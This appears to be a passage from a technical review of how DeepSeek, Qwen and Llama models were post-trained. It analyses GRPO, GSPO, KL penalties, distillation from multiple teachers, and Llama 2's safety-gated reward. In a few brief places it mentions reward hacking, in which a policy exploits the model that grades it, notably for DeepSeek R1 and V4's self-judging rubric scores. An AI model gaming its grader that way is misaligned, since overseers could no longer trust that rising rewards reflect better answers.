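When rewards are simply added together, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in language consistency. Suppose all 16 answers to a problem are correct and well formatted, but eight are entirely in the target language and eight are only 98% in it. The rewards differ by 0.02. Subtracting the mean alone would give advantages of ±0.01, but dividing by the standard deviation makes them ±1. A group with eight correct and eight wrong answers would get the same advantages if nothing else differed. On problems the model has mastered, a stray foreign word can therefore matter as much as a wrong answer does on other problems.

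### What appeared after peer review

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek revised its preprint along the same lines in January 2026. Several entries on the checklist changed.

| Item | Preprint of January 2025 | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping range $\varepsilon$ | Symbol only | 10 |
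| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Symbol only | 0.001 |
| Answers per prompt $G$ | Symbol only | 16 |
| Reference model | Named in the formula | Replaced periodically by the latest policy |
| Reinforcement-learning prompts | No counts | Counts for five categories |
| Helpfulness reward model | Mentioned | Training data described, judging prompt printed |

The clipping range is 10, far above the familiar 0.2, so a token in a good answer can become 11 times as likely in one round of updates instead of 1.2 times. The lower limit is $1-10=-9$. A ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so clipping has no effect on answers with negative advantages.

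It is uncertain whether the limit of 11 applies to whole answers or single tokens. Both versions of the preprint give the ratio for whole answers, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$, whereas DeepSeek's other papers give it for single tokens. Taken literally, the preprint's formula would let the average token in a 1,000-token answer become only 0.24% more likely. DeepSeek probably used the whole-answer formula as shorthand for the single-token one, but the code that would confirm this isn't public.

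Replacing the reference model during training weakens an already small KL penalty. If the penalty held each token to at most twice its probability under the current reference, a token's probability could still grow by a factor of 1,024 by the tenth replacement. DeepSeek says it replaced the reference because R1's training ran for thousands of steps and it wanted to give the policy room to explore. A reader who knew only that the loss contained a KL term would have expected a much tighter limit on the total change.

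DeepSeek's summary table and the text below it appear to give different prompt totals. The table lists 26,000 mathematics, 17,000 code, 22,000 science, 15,000 logic and 66,000 general prompts, or 146,000 in all. The text adds 8,000 bug-fixing problems to the code figure and 12,000 safety prompts to the general figure, which would make 166,000. Safety prompts are 8% of the total if the table is right and 7% if the text is. Their weight in training is unknown, because DeepSeek used reward models only for the last few hundred steps. It kept this phase short because it worried about reward hacking, and the limit acted as a regularizer that the formula doesn't show.

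The revised version also has scores for the model after each stage. These show what the final round of rewards bought.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | First SFT | Reasoning RL | Second SFT | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
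| AlpacaEval 2.0 (chat quality) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The last training round, the only one with a helpfulness reward, added 25.5 points on chat quality and 1.7 on AIME. R1-Zero's AIME score is 71.0 in the first preprint and 77.9 in the revision, though its LiveCodeBench and Codeforces ratings are the same in both. The two versions may describe different checkpoints or evaluation runs.

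It is hard to say how much of this the referees prompted. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek responded to their comments by clarifying technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety, but it does not trace each setting to a comment. The additions did not satisfy everyone. In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a governance researcher describes publishing a critique of the study, which objected that the training data remained opaque and the work was hard to reproduce.

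### V3.2: a new objective under the old name

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025), DeepSeek writes that it "still" uses GRPO, but the printed formula has changed, which DeepSeek does not remark on. The advantage is now the reward minus the group's mean, without division by the standard deviation, although the text still calls this "normalizing". The formula still divides by answer length. In the idealized case, R1's training ascended $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, where $p$ is the success rate, while V3.2's ascends $p$.

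It does explain a correction to the KL penalty. Earlier papers estimated the divergence from a single sampled token as

$$k=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1 .$$

If the token comes from the current policy, the average of $k$ is exactly $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In that sense it was fair of DeepSeek to call the estimator unbiased in the R1 paper. But training follows the gradient of $k$, which is $(1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Averaged over the policy's own tokens, this comes to

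$$-\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a)=\nabla D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction. The printed penalty and the one that training applied were therefore different quantities.

V3.2 multiplies $k$ by $\rho=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, the ratio that already appears in the reward term. By the product rule, the gradient becomes $\rho\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, whose average over tokens drawn from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the gradient of the intended divergence. The two versions differ most on tokens that are far less likely under the current policy than under the reference. If the reference gives a token 40% and the current policy gives it 1%, the old estimator pushes the token's probability up with a weight of 39, and the corrected one with a weight of 3.7 (taking $\rho=1$). DeepSeek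 attributes noisy updates and unstable training to the large weights.

The strength of the penalty also varies by domain. DeepSeek found that mathematics did better with a weak penalty or none, but does not say how strong the penalty was in other domains. The coefficient $\beta$ in the formula stands for several values, none of which DeepSeek published. As a result, two domains with identical rewards could be trained very differently.

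A further addition deals with stale samples, which arise because DeepSeek uses each large batch of answers for several updates. V3.2 ignores an answer's reward term if its advantage is negative and

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}>\delta .$$

DeepSeek does not give the value of $\delta$. If it were 0.2, a wrong answer whose tokens had each become 25% less likely would score 0.29, and the rule would drop it. If they had become only 10% less likely, the answer would score 0.11 and stay. The rule never drops correct answers, however stale they are. If DeepSeek kept R1's clipping range, this rule would be the only part of the formula that stops training from pushing down a wrong answer that has already become much less likely. Because the rule discards only bad outcomes, it makes V3.2's objective asymmetric in the opposite direction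 from a risk-sensitive one.

DeepSeek excludes very unlikely tokens when it samples answers, and for V3.2 it applies the same exclusions when it computes $\pi_\theta$. The policy in the formula therefore covers only the allowed tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If those tokens hold 95% of the probability, a token at 19% counts as 20%.

DeepSeek began V3.2's training with specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and web search, as well as specialists in writing and general questions. It trained each specialist separately with reinforcement learning, then used examples they generated to train a single model. That model performed slightly worse than the specialists until a final round of reinforcement learning on all domains together closed the gap. In this round, DeepSeek used a rule-based reward, a length penalty and a language reward for reasoning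 and agentic tasks, while a language model graded general answers against criteria written for each prompt. The final round therefore maximized an average reward whose weights DeepSeek did not publish.

### V4's specialists and their judge

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion. DeepSeek again began with specialists, each trained with SFT and then GRPO, but it entirely replaced the mixed round of reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation. Less than five months earlier, DeepSeek had recommended the mixed round as a way to balance domains without forgetting. It now says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that occurs under mixed reinforcement learning.

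V4 has three reasoning modes, called Non-think, Think High and Think Max. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for them, with a different length penalty and context window for each, but doesn't publish the size or form of the penalties. The average reward is accuracy minus the length penalty, so the size of the penalty can determine whether short or long solutions earn more. Suppose a short solution of 2,000 tokens is right 70% of the time and a long one of 20,000 tokens is right 85% of the time. With a penalty of 0.01 per thousand tokens, the short solution has the higher average reward, 0.68 to 0.65. With a penalty of 0.001, the long one does, 0.83 to 0.70.

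On Humanity's Last Exam, V4-Pro scores 7.7 in Non-think mode, 34.5 in Think High and 37.7 in Think Max. These differences don't isolate the effect of the penalty, because Think Max also has an extra instruction in its prompt and DeepSeek tested the modes with context windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens, respectively.

For tasks that no program can check, DeepSeek now has the policy grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, instead of training a reward model that outputs a single score. Reinforcement learning improves both the policy's answers and its grading. DeepSeek argues that this lets the judge use the model's full reasoning ability and requires only a small number of human annotations.

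V4's judge changes with every update, so the reward is $r_\theta(x,y)$ rather than the usual fixed function $r(x,y)$, a difference the GRPO formula doesn't show. A rising average reward could therefore mean better answers or a more lenient judge. Uniform leniency doesn't affect the updates, because adding 0.1 to every score in a group also raises the mean by 0.1 and leaves the advantages unchanged. But a growing preference for the model's own style would affect them, because it changes the ranking within the group. Any safeguard against this must come from the judge's training, and DeepSeek doesn't say what the judge is rewarded for. It calls the scores highly robust without reporting a test of them, even though it had warned in the R1 paper that a policy may find ways to exploit a model that grades it.

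The rubrics also matter for the claim about worst-case objectives. The judge might average the criteria, as for Nemotron 3.5 Super's alignment teacher, or require an answer to meet all of them, as in Olmo 3's instruction-following reward. DeepSeek does not publish the rubrics or how it combines their criteria.

The software that recovers from interruptions could also have changed the objective. Other jobs can interrupt a run on DeepSeek's cluster at any time, and longer answers are more likely to be interrupted. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would therefore skew the batch toward short ones. If the chance of interruption were 5% per thousand tokens, for example, a 2,000-token answer would finish undisturbed 90% of the time and a 20,000-token answer only 36% of the time. DeepSeek points out this bias and saves every token as the model generates it, so that an answer can resume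 where it stopped.

### Merging more than ten teachers

The specialists then became teachers for the released model, an arrangement that NVIDIA also adopted for Nemotron 3 Ultra. With $q_i$ for teacher $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, DeepSeek minimizes

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q_i),$$

where $N$ is more than ten.

A vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, is enough to see how this works. One teacher gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04, and the other gives 0.04, 0.32 and 0.64. For a student at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, the divergence from the first teacher is

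$$0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.64}+0.50\ln\tfrac{0.50}{0.32}+0.25\ln\tfrac{0.25}{0.04}=-0.235+0.223+0.458=0.446 .$$

By symmetry, its divergence from the second teacher is the same. The table compares it with two other students.

| Student's probabilities (A, B, C) | Divergence from teacher 1 | Divergence from teacher 2 | Loss, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Loss, weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64, 0.32, 0.04 | 0 | 1.66 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
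| 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | **0.45** | 0.45 |
| 0.57, 0.37, 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.41 | 0.71 | **0.15** |

When the weights sum to one, the best student is the teachers' weighted geometric mean, $\prod_i q_i^{w_i}$, rescaled to sum to one. With equal weights, B gets the highest probability even though it is neither teacher's top choice, because each teacher assigns very little probability to the other's top choice. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the student is close to the first teacher and far from the second.

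As written, the formula would produce such compromises everywhere, because its sum includes every teacher for every text. But DeepSeek also says that the student learns from whichever expert suits the task, such as the mathematics expert on mathematics problems. Its engineering notes fit this description, since the software sorts training samples by teacher and keeps at most one teacher's output layer in memory at a time. With one teacher per prompt, the student can in principle match each teacher on that teacher's own prompts. The weights matter only where it falls short, because they set how much each domain's shortfall adds to the loss.

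DeepSeek says that such weights typically reflect each expert's relative importance, but it gives no values for V4. How the weights are set matters for the claim about robustness. A worst-case merge would keep shifting weight towards the teacher that the student matches least well, but DeepSeek doesn't mention any such shifting. Fixed importance weights can leave the student matching one teacher poorly, as in the last row of the table.

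The divergence covers the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. NVIDIA chose a method that takes less compute and uses only the token the student sampled. In the example, the student at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25 learning from teacher 1 would get an advantage of +0.94 for writing A, −0.45 for B and −1.83 for C. The resulting updates average out correctly over many samples, but any one of them can mislead. If the student writes C, the update lowers the raw score for C and raises the others in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so B rises twice as much as A. The full calculation raises A, lowers C by the same amount and leaves B unchanged. Zhang (2026) describes this weakness in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, noting that a penalty on a sampled token suppresses it without indicating what the teacher would put in its place.

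DeepSeek says that the less computationally demanding method often makes training unstable, but gives no comparison to support this. NVIDIA's trial found no overall benefit from using the full vocabulary. Zhang treats industrial reports such as V4's as records of what developers use, separate from research papers that test how the methods work, and it seems right to treat DeepSeek's claim the same way.

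### Matching a teacher and maximizing reward

The loss in V4's last stage, like Nemotron's distillation loss, contains no task reward. If a teacher answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a student that matches the teacher perfectly has a loss of zero and is also right 60% of the time. A student that is always right has a loss of at least $\ln(1/0.6)=0.51$, so training on this loss would push its accuracy on that question down toward 60%.

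One could object that distillation maximizes reward by another route. As Zhang notes, and as NVIDIA's update for Nemotron 3 Ultra illustrates, the log ratio of teacher to student can itself serve as a reward. The connection is even closer if the teacher has reached the optimum of its own training, $q=\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Substituting this into the divergence gives

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|q)=\log Z-\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

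The student that minimizes the left side also maximizes the teacher's expected reward minus its KL penalty. Real teachers don't satisfy the condition, because their training stops early, clips updates and, if DeepSeek followed R1's recipe, repeatedly replaces the reference model. The student copies whatever the teacher does, including behavior that no reward encouraged.

The phrase "trained to maximize expected reward" is thus accurate for the reinforcement-learning stage of V4's teachers, apart from the length penalties and the changing judge. The released V4 model was trained in its last stage to resemble those teachers. For V3.2, the phrase described the released model's last stage.

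### What the V4 report leaves out

| Item | What DeepSeek publishes for V4 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | GRPO by name, and the distillation formula | The clipping range and the masking threshold |
| Reward source | Rule-based checkers, tests, and the policy as judge | The rubrics, how their scores combine, and the judge's own reward |
| Reward and task weights | A symbol for each teacher's weight | Every value, and the constants in the length penalties |
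| Advantage normalization | A reference to earlier papers | Whether the specialists' training divides by the standard deviation |
| Regularizer | A passing mention of reference models | The KL coefficients and the domains they apply to |
| Prompt selection | Examples of domains | The training data and each domain's share |
| Checkpoint selection | Nothing | The length of training and the rule for stopping |

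For the specialists' reinforcement learning, DeepSeek says only that its settings were "closely aligned" with two of its 2025 papers, apparently those on R1 and V3.2. R1's formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation, but V3.2's does not. DeepSeek also says that it adapted V3.2's pipeline, so V3.2's formula is more likely. The reviewed version of the R1 paper gives a clipping range of 10 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. The V3.2 paper gives no value for either, and its KL coefficient varies by domain.

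DeepSeek (2026) also published a model card for V4, which covers training in far less detail. It describes post-training as work with question-and-answer pairs that the research team writes or annotates, by hand or automatically. The card mentions no reinforcement learning, reward or teacher, so anyone relying on it alone would conclude that V4 had only SFT. It discloses that a small portion of the pairs may be based on anonymized user input. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026), a page for customers who run the model on NVIDIA's service, describes the objective more fully than DeepSeek's own card. It names SFT, GRPO and on-policy distillation in the right order, but lists the collection and labeling of training data as "Undisclosed".

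## Qwen: what the reports and the algorithm papers each disclose

Alibaba's Qwen team describes its released models in technical reports, which cover training stages, data and rewards with almost no mathematics. The training formulas are in a separate algorithm paper that barely identifies the models trained with them. A reader therefore has to decide which documents belong together to work out the objective used for a Qwen model.

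*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes SFT on more than a million examples, then DPO, then GRPO. For the DPO stage, the SFT model answered new questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic. The team used answers that passed its checks as the preferred responses and those that failed as the rejected ones, producing about 150,000 pairs. The team gives the learning rate but not the loss or $\beta$.

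The GRPO stage used a reward model trained on human and automated preference labels. The labels were based on six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and lack of bias. The team doesn't explain what labelers did when the criteria conflicted, so readers can't tell how far helpfulness could make up for harm.

The model generated eight answers to each question. The batch size and the number of answers per round were both 2,048, which suggests that each round used 256 questions and made a single update. If so, the undisclosed clipping range hardly matters, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2's on-policy training.

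The team trained first on the questions whose eight answers had the most varied reward scores, so questions whose answers all scored equally badly came last. A worst-case objective would put those questions first. The rule for SFT data was stricter and depended on the lowest verdict, because the team kept an answer only if every one of its scoring systems judged the answer flawless.

### Four stages without an equation

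*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers eight open-weight models. The two that later served as teachers, Qwen3-235B-A22B (235 billion parameters, 22 billion active) and Qwen3-32B, went through four stages of post-training.

| Stage | What Qwen discloses | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT on long solutions | How it filtered questions and answers | Number of examples |
| 2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning | GRPO by name, 3,995 questions with checkers | Formula, clipping range, KL coefficient, answers per question |
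| 3. SFT on answers with and without reasoning | Where both kinds of answer came from | Their proportions |
| 4. General reinforcement learning | Three kinds of reward, more than 20 tasks | Algorithm, reward weights, task shares |

The questions in stage 2 had to be new to the model, varied, as hard as possible, and still "learnable" for the model stage 1 produced. Qwen does not define "learnable" with a pass rate. The learnability requirement presumably removed questions that the model never solved, and the preference for difficulty removed easy ones.

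Over 170 training steps, the larger model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1. The test has 30 questions, so the model gained an average of 4.5 correct answers per attempt. Qwen found that large batches, many answers per question and off-policy training all helped. Off-policy training uses answers generated by an earlier version of the model, so the undisclosed clipping range could make a real difference here, unlike in Qwen2.5's GRPO stage.

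The team also kept the model's entropy (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens) steady or slowly rising. The team doesn't say how, so it's unclear whether it changed the objective itself, for example with an entropy bonus in the loss, or only the updates, for example with a different clipping range.

Stage 4 combined rule-based checks, scores from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct for how well an answer matched a reference, and a reward model trained on human preferences. As with Olmo 3's mathematics and chat rewards, the balance among these rewards depends on whether training divides the advantage by the standard deviation. Readers can't tell whether it did, because Qwen names no algorithm for this stage.

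Qwen measured how the last two stages changed the scores of its 32B model, whose answers Olmo 3 later learned from. With reasoning switched on, AIME 2024 fell from 83.8 to 81.4 and LiveCodeBench from 68.4 to 65.7. The team writes that it accepted these losses in exchange for versatility. Across the 12 benchmarks with scores from before and after these stages, the average rose from 70.6 to 77.5 and the lowest score rose from 50.4 to 65.7. A developer would therefore have made the same choice whether it wanted to raise the average or only the lowest score.

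### Six models trained to match a teacher

Qwen trained the other six Qwen3 models, which have 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, by distillation. It first trained them on answers from larger models, then used on-policy distillation with Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B as the teacher. Qwen doesn't give a formula or say whether the KL divergence is forward or reverse.

The team compared this method with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, starting from the same 8B checkpoint. In the table, "any of 64" is the share of questions the model answered correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

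| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024, average | AIME 2024, any of 64 | AIME 2025, average | AIME 2025, any of 64 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0 | 90.0 | 42.8 | 83.3 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 90.0 | 55.5 | 83.3 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 93.3 | 65.5 | 86.7 | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve, without increasing the number it could solve at all. The Qwen team argues that distillation did increase that number. The evidence for this is weak because the difference is one question in each year's test (93.3% of 30 questions is 28, and 90% is 27). The gains in average accuracy and the tenfold reduction in compute are much clearer.

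GRPO, which the report describes in its section on reasoning, is therefore not the objective used to train Qwen3-8B or the other five distilled models.

### GSPO: one ratio for the whole answer

Two months after the Qwen3 report, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a replacement for GRPO, known as GSPO. GRPO gives every token its own ratio of new to old probability. GSPO gives the whole answer a single ratio:

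$$J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_iA_i,\;\text{clip}(s_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\Big],\qquad s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

The exponent $1/|y_i|$ makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios. The advantage $A_i$ is the same as in the original GRPO, including the division by the standard deviation.

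The table shows an answer of four tokens with an advantage of +1, using the clipping ranges from Zheng and colleagues' experiments. With these ranges, GRPO stops reinforcing a good token when its ratio exceeds 1.27, and GSPO stops reinforcing a good answer when its ratio exceeds 1.0004. The last two columns give the weight on each token's gradient before either method divides by length.

| Token | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Weight in GRPO | Weight in GSPO |
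|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 0 (clipped) | 1 |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 40% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |

The four ratios multiply to 1, so $s=1$ and GSPO treats the answer as unchanged. If every token had become 0.1% more likely, GRPO would clip nothing. But $s$ would be 1.001, and GSPO would drop the entire answer from the update.

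The limit of 1.0004 applies to the average token, so a 1,000-token answer can become 49% more likely as a whole before clipping takes effect, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times as likely.

Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO's token-level ratios fail to correct for samples from an older version of the model. Such ratios work only when averaged over many samples, and GRPO has just one at each token position. They say the resulting noise builds up over long answers and can cause a collapse from which training does not recover. They also argue that the correction should apply to whole answers because the reward does.

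The problem is worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. In a 48-layer Qwen3 model, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same answer changed after one update. To make GRPO work, the team had to record the old expert choices and reuse them when computing the ratios, a technique called Routing Replay. GSPO trained stably without Routing Replay and scored higher for the same compute, even though it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

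Outside researchers have questioned the explanation. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares a version of GSPO with one that keeps the clipping but does not weight by the sequence ratio. The learning curves mostly overlap, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from the clipping. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that large changes at individual tokens can cancel out in the average, as in the table, and that dropping a whole answer wastes tokens that had barely changed.

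GSPO trains toward much the same goal as GRPO. When the answers come from the current policy, every importance ratio is 1 and the two methods have identical gradients, so GSPO keeps GRPO's emphasis on very easy and very hard prompts and its division by length. GSPO differs in how it handles answers sampled from earlier versions of the policy, but it does not give bad outcomes extra weight.

### Attaching the paper to a model

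Zheng and colleagues write that they applied GSPO to "the latest Qwen3 models" without naming them. Qwen's post on the algorithm adds the names Instruct, Coder and Thinking in brackets. Instruct and Thinking match Qwen3-2507, the July 2025 update in which, according to Qwen's documentation, the team returned to separate models for direct answers and for reasoning. *Qwen3’s Agentic Advance*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same connection and lists the training data and methods of these models as undisclosed.

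Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 have the same size and nearly the same name, but the documents connect the first with GRPO and the second with GSPO. The later model's rewards also can't be inferred from the Qwen3 report, because the team may have changed them.

How much the documents support depends on the exact claim. For Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, they compare as follows.

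| Claim | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Some of its reinforcement learning used GSPO | Qwen's post names the Instruct models | Well |
| All of its reinforcement learning used GSPO | None | Unknown |
| The advantage included division by the standard deviation | The published GSPO formula | Likely, if Qwen used the formula unchanged |
| The upper clipping limit was 1.0004 | An experiment on another model | Weakly |
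| There was no KL penalty | The formula has none, but the paper omits the term "for brevity" | Not at all |

The other model in the fourth row is an experimental one trained from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The released Qwen3-30B-A3B from the original series learned by distillation, so the paper's settings don't describe that model either. The paper also defines GSPO-token, a variant meant for multi-turn tasks that can assign different advantages to tokens in the same answer. Qwen might have used it for Qwen3-Coder, but its post doesn't specify which version it used for which model.

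Attributing a paper's algorithm to a released model requires, at minimum, a statement from the developer that names the model. Shared authorship is not enough, since the GSPO paper and the Qwen3 report have several authors in common, but the report describes GRPO. Knowing the algorithm establishes only what its definition fixes, so clipping ranges, penalties and rewards need evidence from the run itself.

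On the checklist, the later models have a better entry for the loss and worse entries for almost everything else.

| Item | Qwen2.5, GRPO stage | Qwen3, four-stage models | Qwen3-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Name only | Name only, for stage 2 | GSPO formula, settings unconfirmed |
| Reward source | Reward model, six criteria | Three kinds of reward | Missing |
| Reward and task weights | Missing | Missing | Missing |
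| Advantage normalization | Only by reference to GRPO | Only by reference to GRPO | In the GSPO formula |
| Regularizer | Missing | Entropy control, method missing | Missing |
| Prompt selection | Most varied scores first | Four criteria, for stage 2 | Missing |
| Checkpoint selection | Missing | Missing | Missing |

Qwen's code repository lists a post with detailed results for Qwen3-2507 as "coming soon". A post on test scores may not fill these gaps, even if it appears.

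### Qwen3.5 and after

Qwen continued to publish reports for its multimodal models, including *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) and *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2025). The main series has less documentation. Alibaba announced Qwen3.5 in a post, and *What Broke & Why*, a guide to reinforcement learning from November 2026, still lists the Qwen3.5 technical report as forthcoming.

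Outsiders can train Qwen3.5 further. *TRACE* (2026) describes SFT and GRPO on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 32 prompts per update and eight attempts at each. These numbers come from a research project that started from Alibaba's finished model, although a search for Qwen3.5's own training settings could easily turn them up.

Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 Max in July 2026. The Indian Express' *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.8 Max days after Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company said the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and promised to release open weights soon, but gave no other technical details. At least one smaller model in the series is available to download, since the software developer Simon Willison runs Qwen 3.8 27B on his laptop.

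Alibaba released its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, in November 2026 without open weights, according to Qatar Day's *Alibaba Launches New Qwen4-Max AI Model with Advanced Coding Capabilities* (2026). The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* covers the model's coding scores and new security measures but not its training. Unless Alibaba publishes a training recipe, it now counts as a closed developer for its leading model.

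A company can disclose how it trained a model without releasing the weights. Qwen2.5-Turbo and Qwen2.5-Plus were also proprietary, and the Qwen2.5 report covered them along with the open models. Alibaba has promised smaller Qwen4 models, which may come with their own report. Readers would then need evidence that Qwen4-Max was trained the same way, because the largest Qwen3 model and most of the smaller ones had different objectives at the end of training.

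## Llama: from detailed reports to none

Meta published the full reinforcement-learning objective for Llama 2 in 2023. Less than two years later, it announced Llama 4 without a technical report. In April 2026, it described the reinforcement-learning objective of its new flagship, Muse Spark, in one sentence. A report on a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, partly reversed the trend in October 2026. The Llama papers are good evidence about models that Meta has since replaced.

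### Llama 2: a safety score that overrides helpfulness

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) criticizes the fine-tuning behind closed products as "often not transparent or easily reproducible" and describes its own team's process at length. The team began with SFT on 27,540 written examples. Annotators then made more than 1.4 million comparisons between pairs of answers, judging them for helpfulness or for safety. The team trained a separate reward model for each goal because a single model might struggle when the two conflict.

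Five rounds of RLHF followed. The early rounds used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest reward. The smaller models also trained on the large model's highest-reward answers. Because rejected answers are left out of training, the loss is the same whether they were dull or harmful.

For the last round, the team added PPO, which does take bad answers into account. The objective was the usual one for RLHF, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with the policy before PPO as the reference model. The team built the reward, $\tilde R_c$, by combining the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1:

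$$R_c(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is tagged as a safety prompt, or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad \tilde R_c=\text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c)\big).$$

The logit, $\log\frac{r}{1-r}$, turns a score into log-odds, and whitening rescales the results to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.

Suppose a user asks how to lose weight quickly. Answer A is a detailed plan built on dangerous fasting, answer B is vague, and answer C is a detailed plan with barely enough caution. The scores are invented.

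| | Helpfulness | Safety | Plain average | Combined reward, ordinary prompt | Combined reward, tagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Answer B | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Answer C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The rule ranks A last because its safety score is below 0.15, so its helpfulness does not count. A plain average would rank A above B. On an ordinary prompt, raising the safety score from 0.10 to 0.20 raises the reward from 0.10 to 0.90, and raising it further has no effect on the reward.

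### A constraint inside an average

For a single answer, this rule works much like a constraint. If the safety score is below the threshold, no amount of helpfulness can make up for it, whereas in a weighted sum of the two scores, more helpfulness could always offset some lack of safety.

The objective is still an average across answers, and an unsafe answer lowers that average by only a finite amount. For example, a cautious policy might earn a combined reward of 0.6 on every answer, while a bolder one earns 0.7 on safe answers and 0.05 on unsafe ones. In log-odds, these rewards are 0.41, 0.85 and −2.94. Ignoring the KL penalty, the bolder policy has the higher average log-odds until about 12% of its answers are unsafe. A true constraint would set a limit on unsafe answers and reject any policy that exceeded it, however well it did otherwise.

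The threshold also misses many unsafe answers. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but they made up only 55% of all the unsafe answers. On an ordinary prompt, an unsafe answer that scores 0.15 or higher is rewarded for helpfulness alone.

The logit also makes the objective depend on how much scores vary. Its slope falls until 0.5 and rises after that, like the slope of the arcsine curve that results from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Two answers that score 0.20 each have average log-odds of −1.39, while a pair scoring 0.01 and 0.39, with the same mean score, averages −2.52. The objective therefore favors consistent scores among poor answers and varied scores among good ones.

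Llama 2 fits the first half of the claim about frontier developers, since its training maximized an average. It complicates the second half because the quantity being averaged gave low safety scores priority over everything else. The expectation and the KL term alone don't show this priority.

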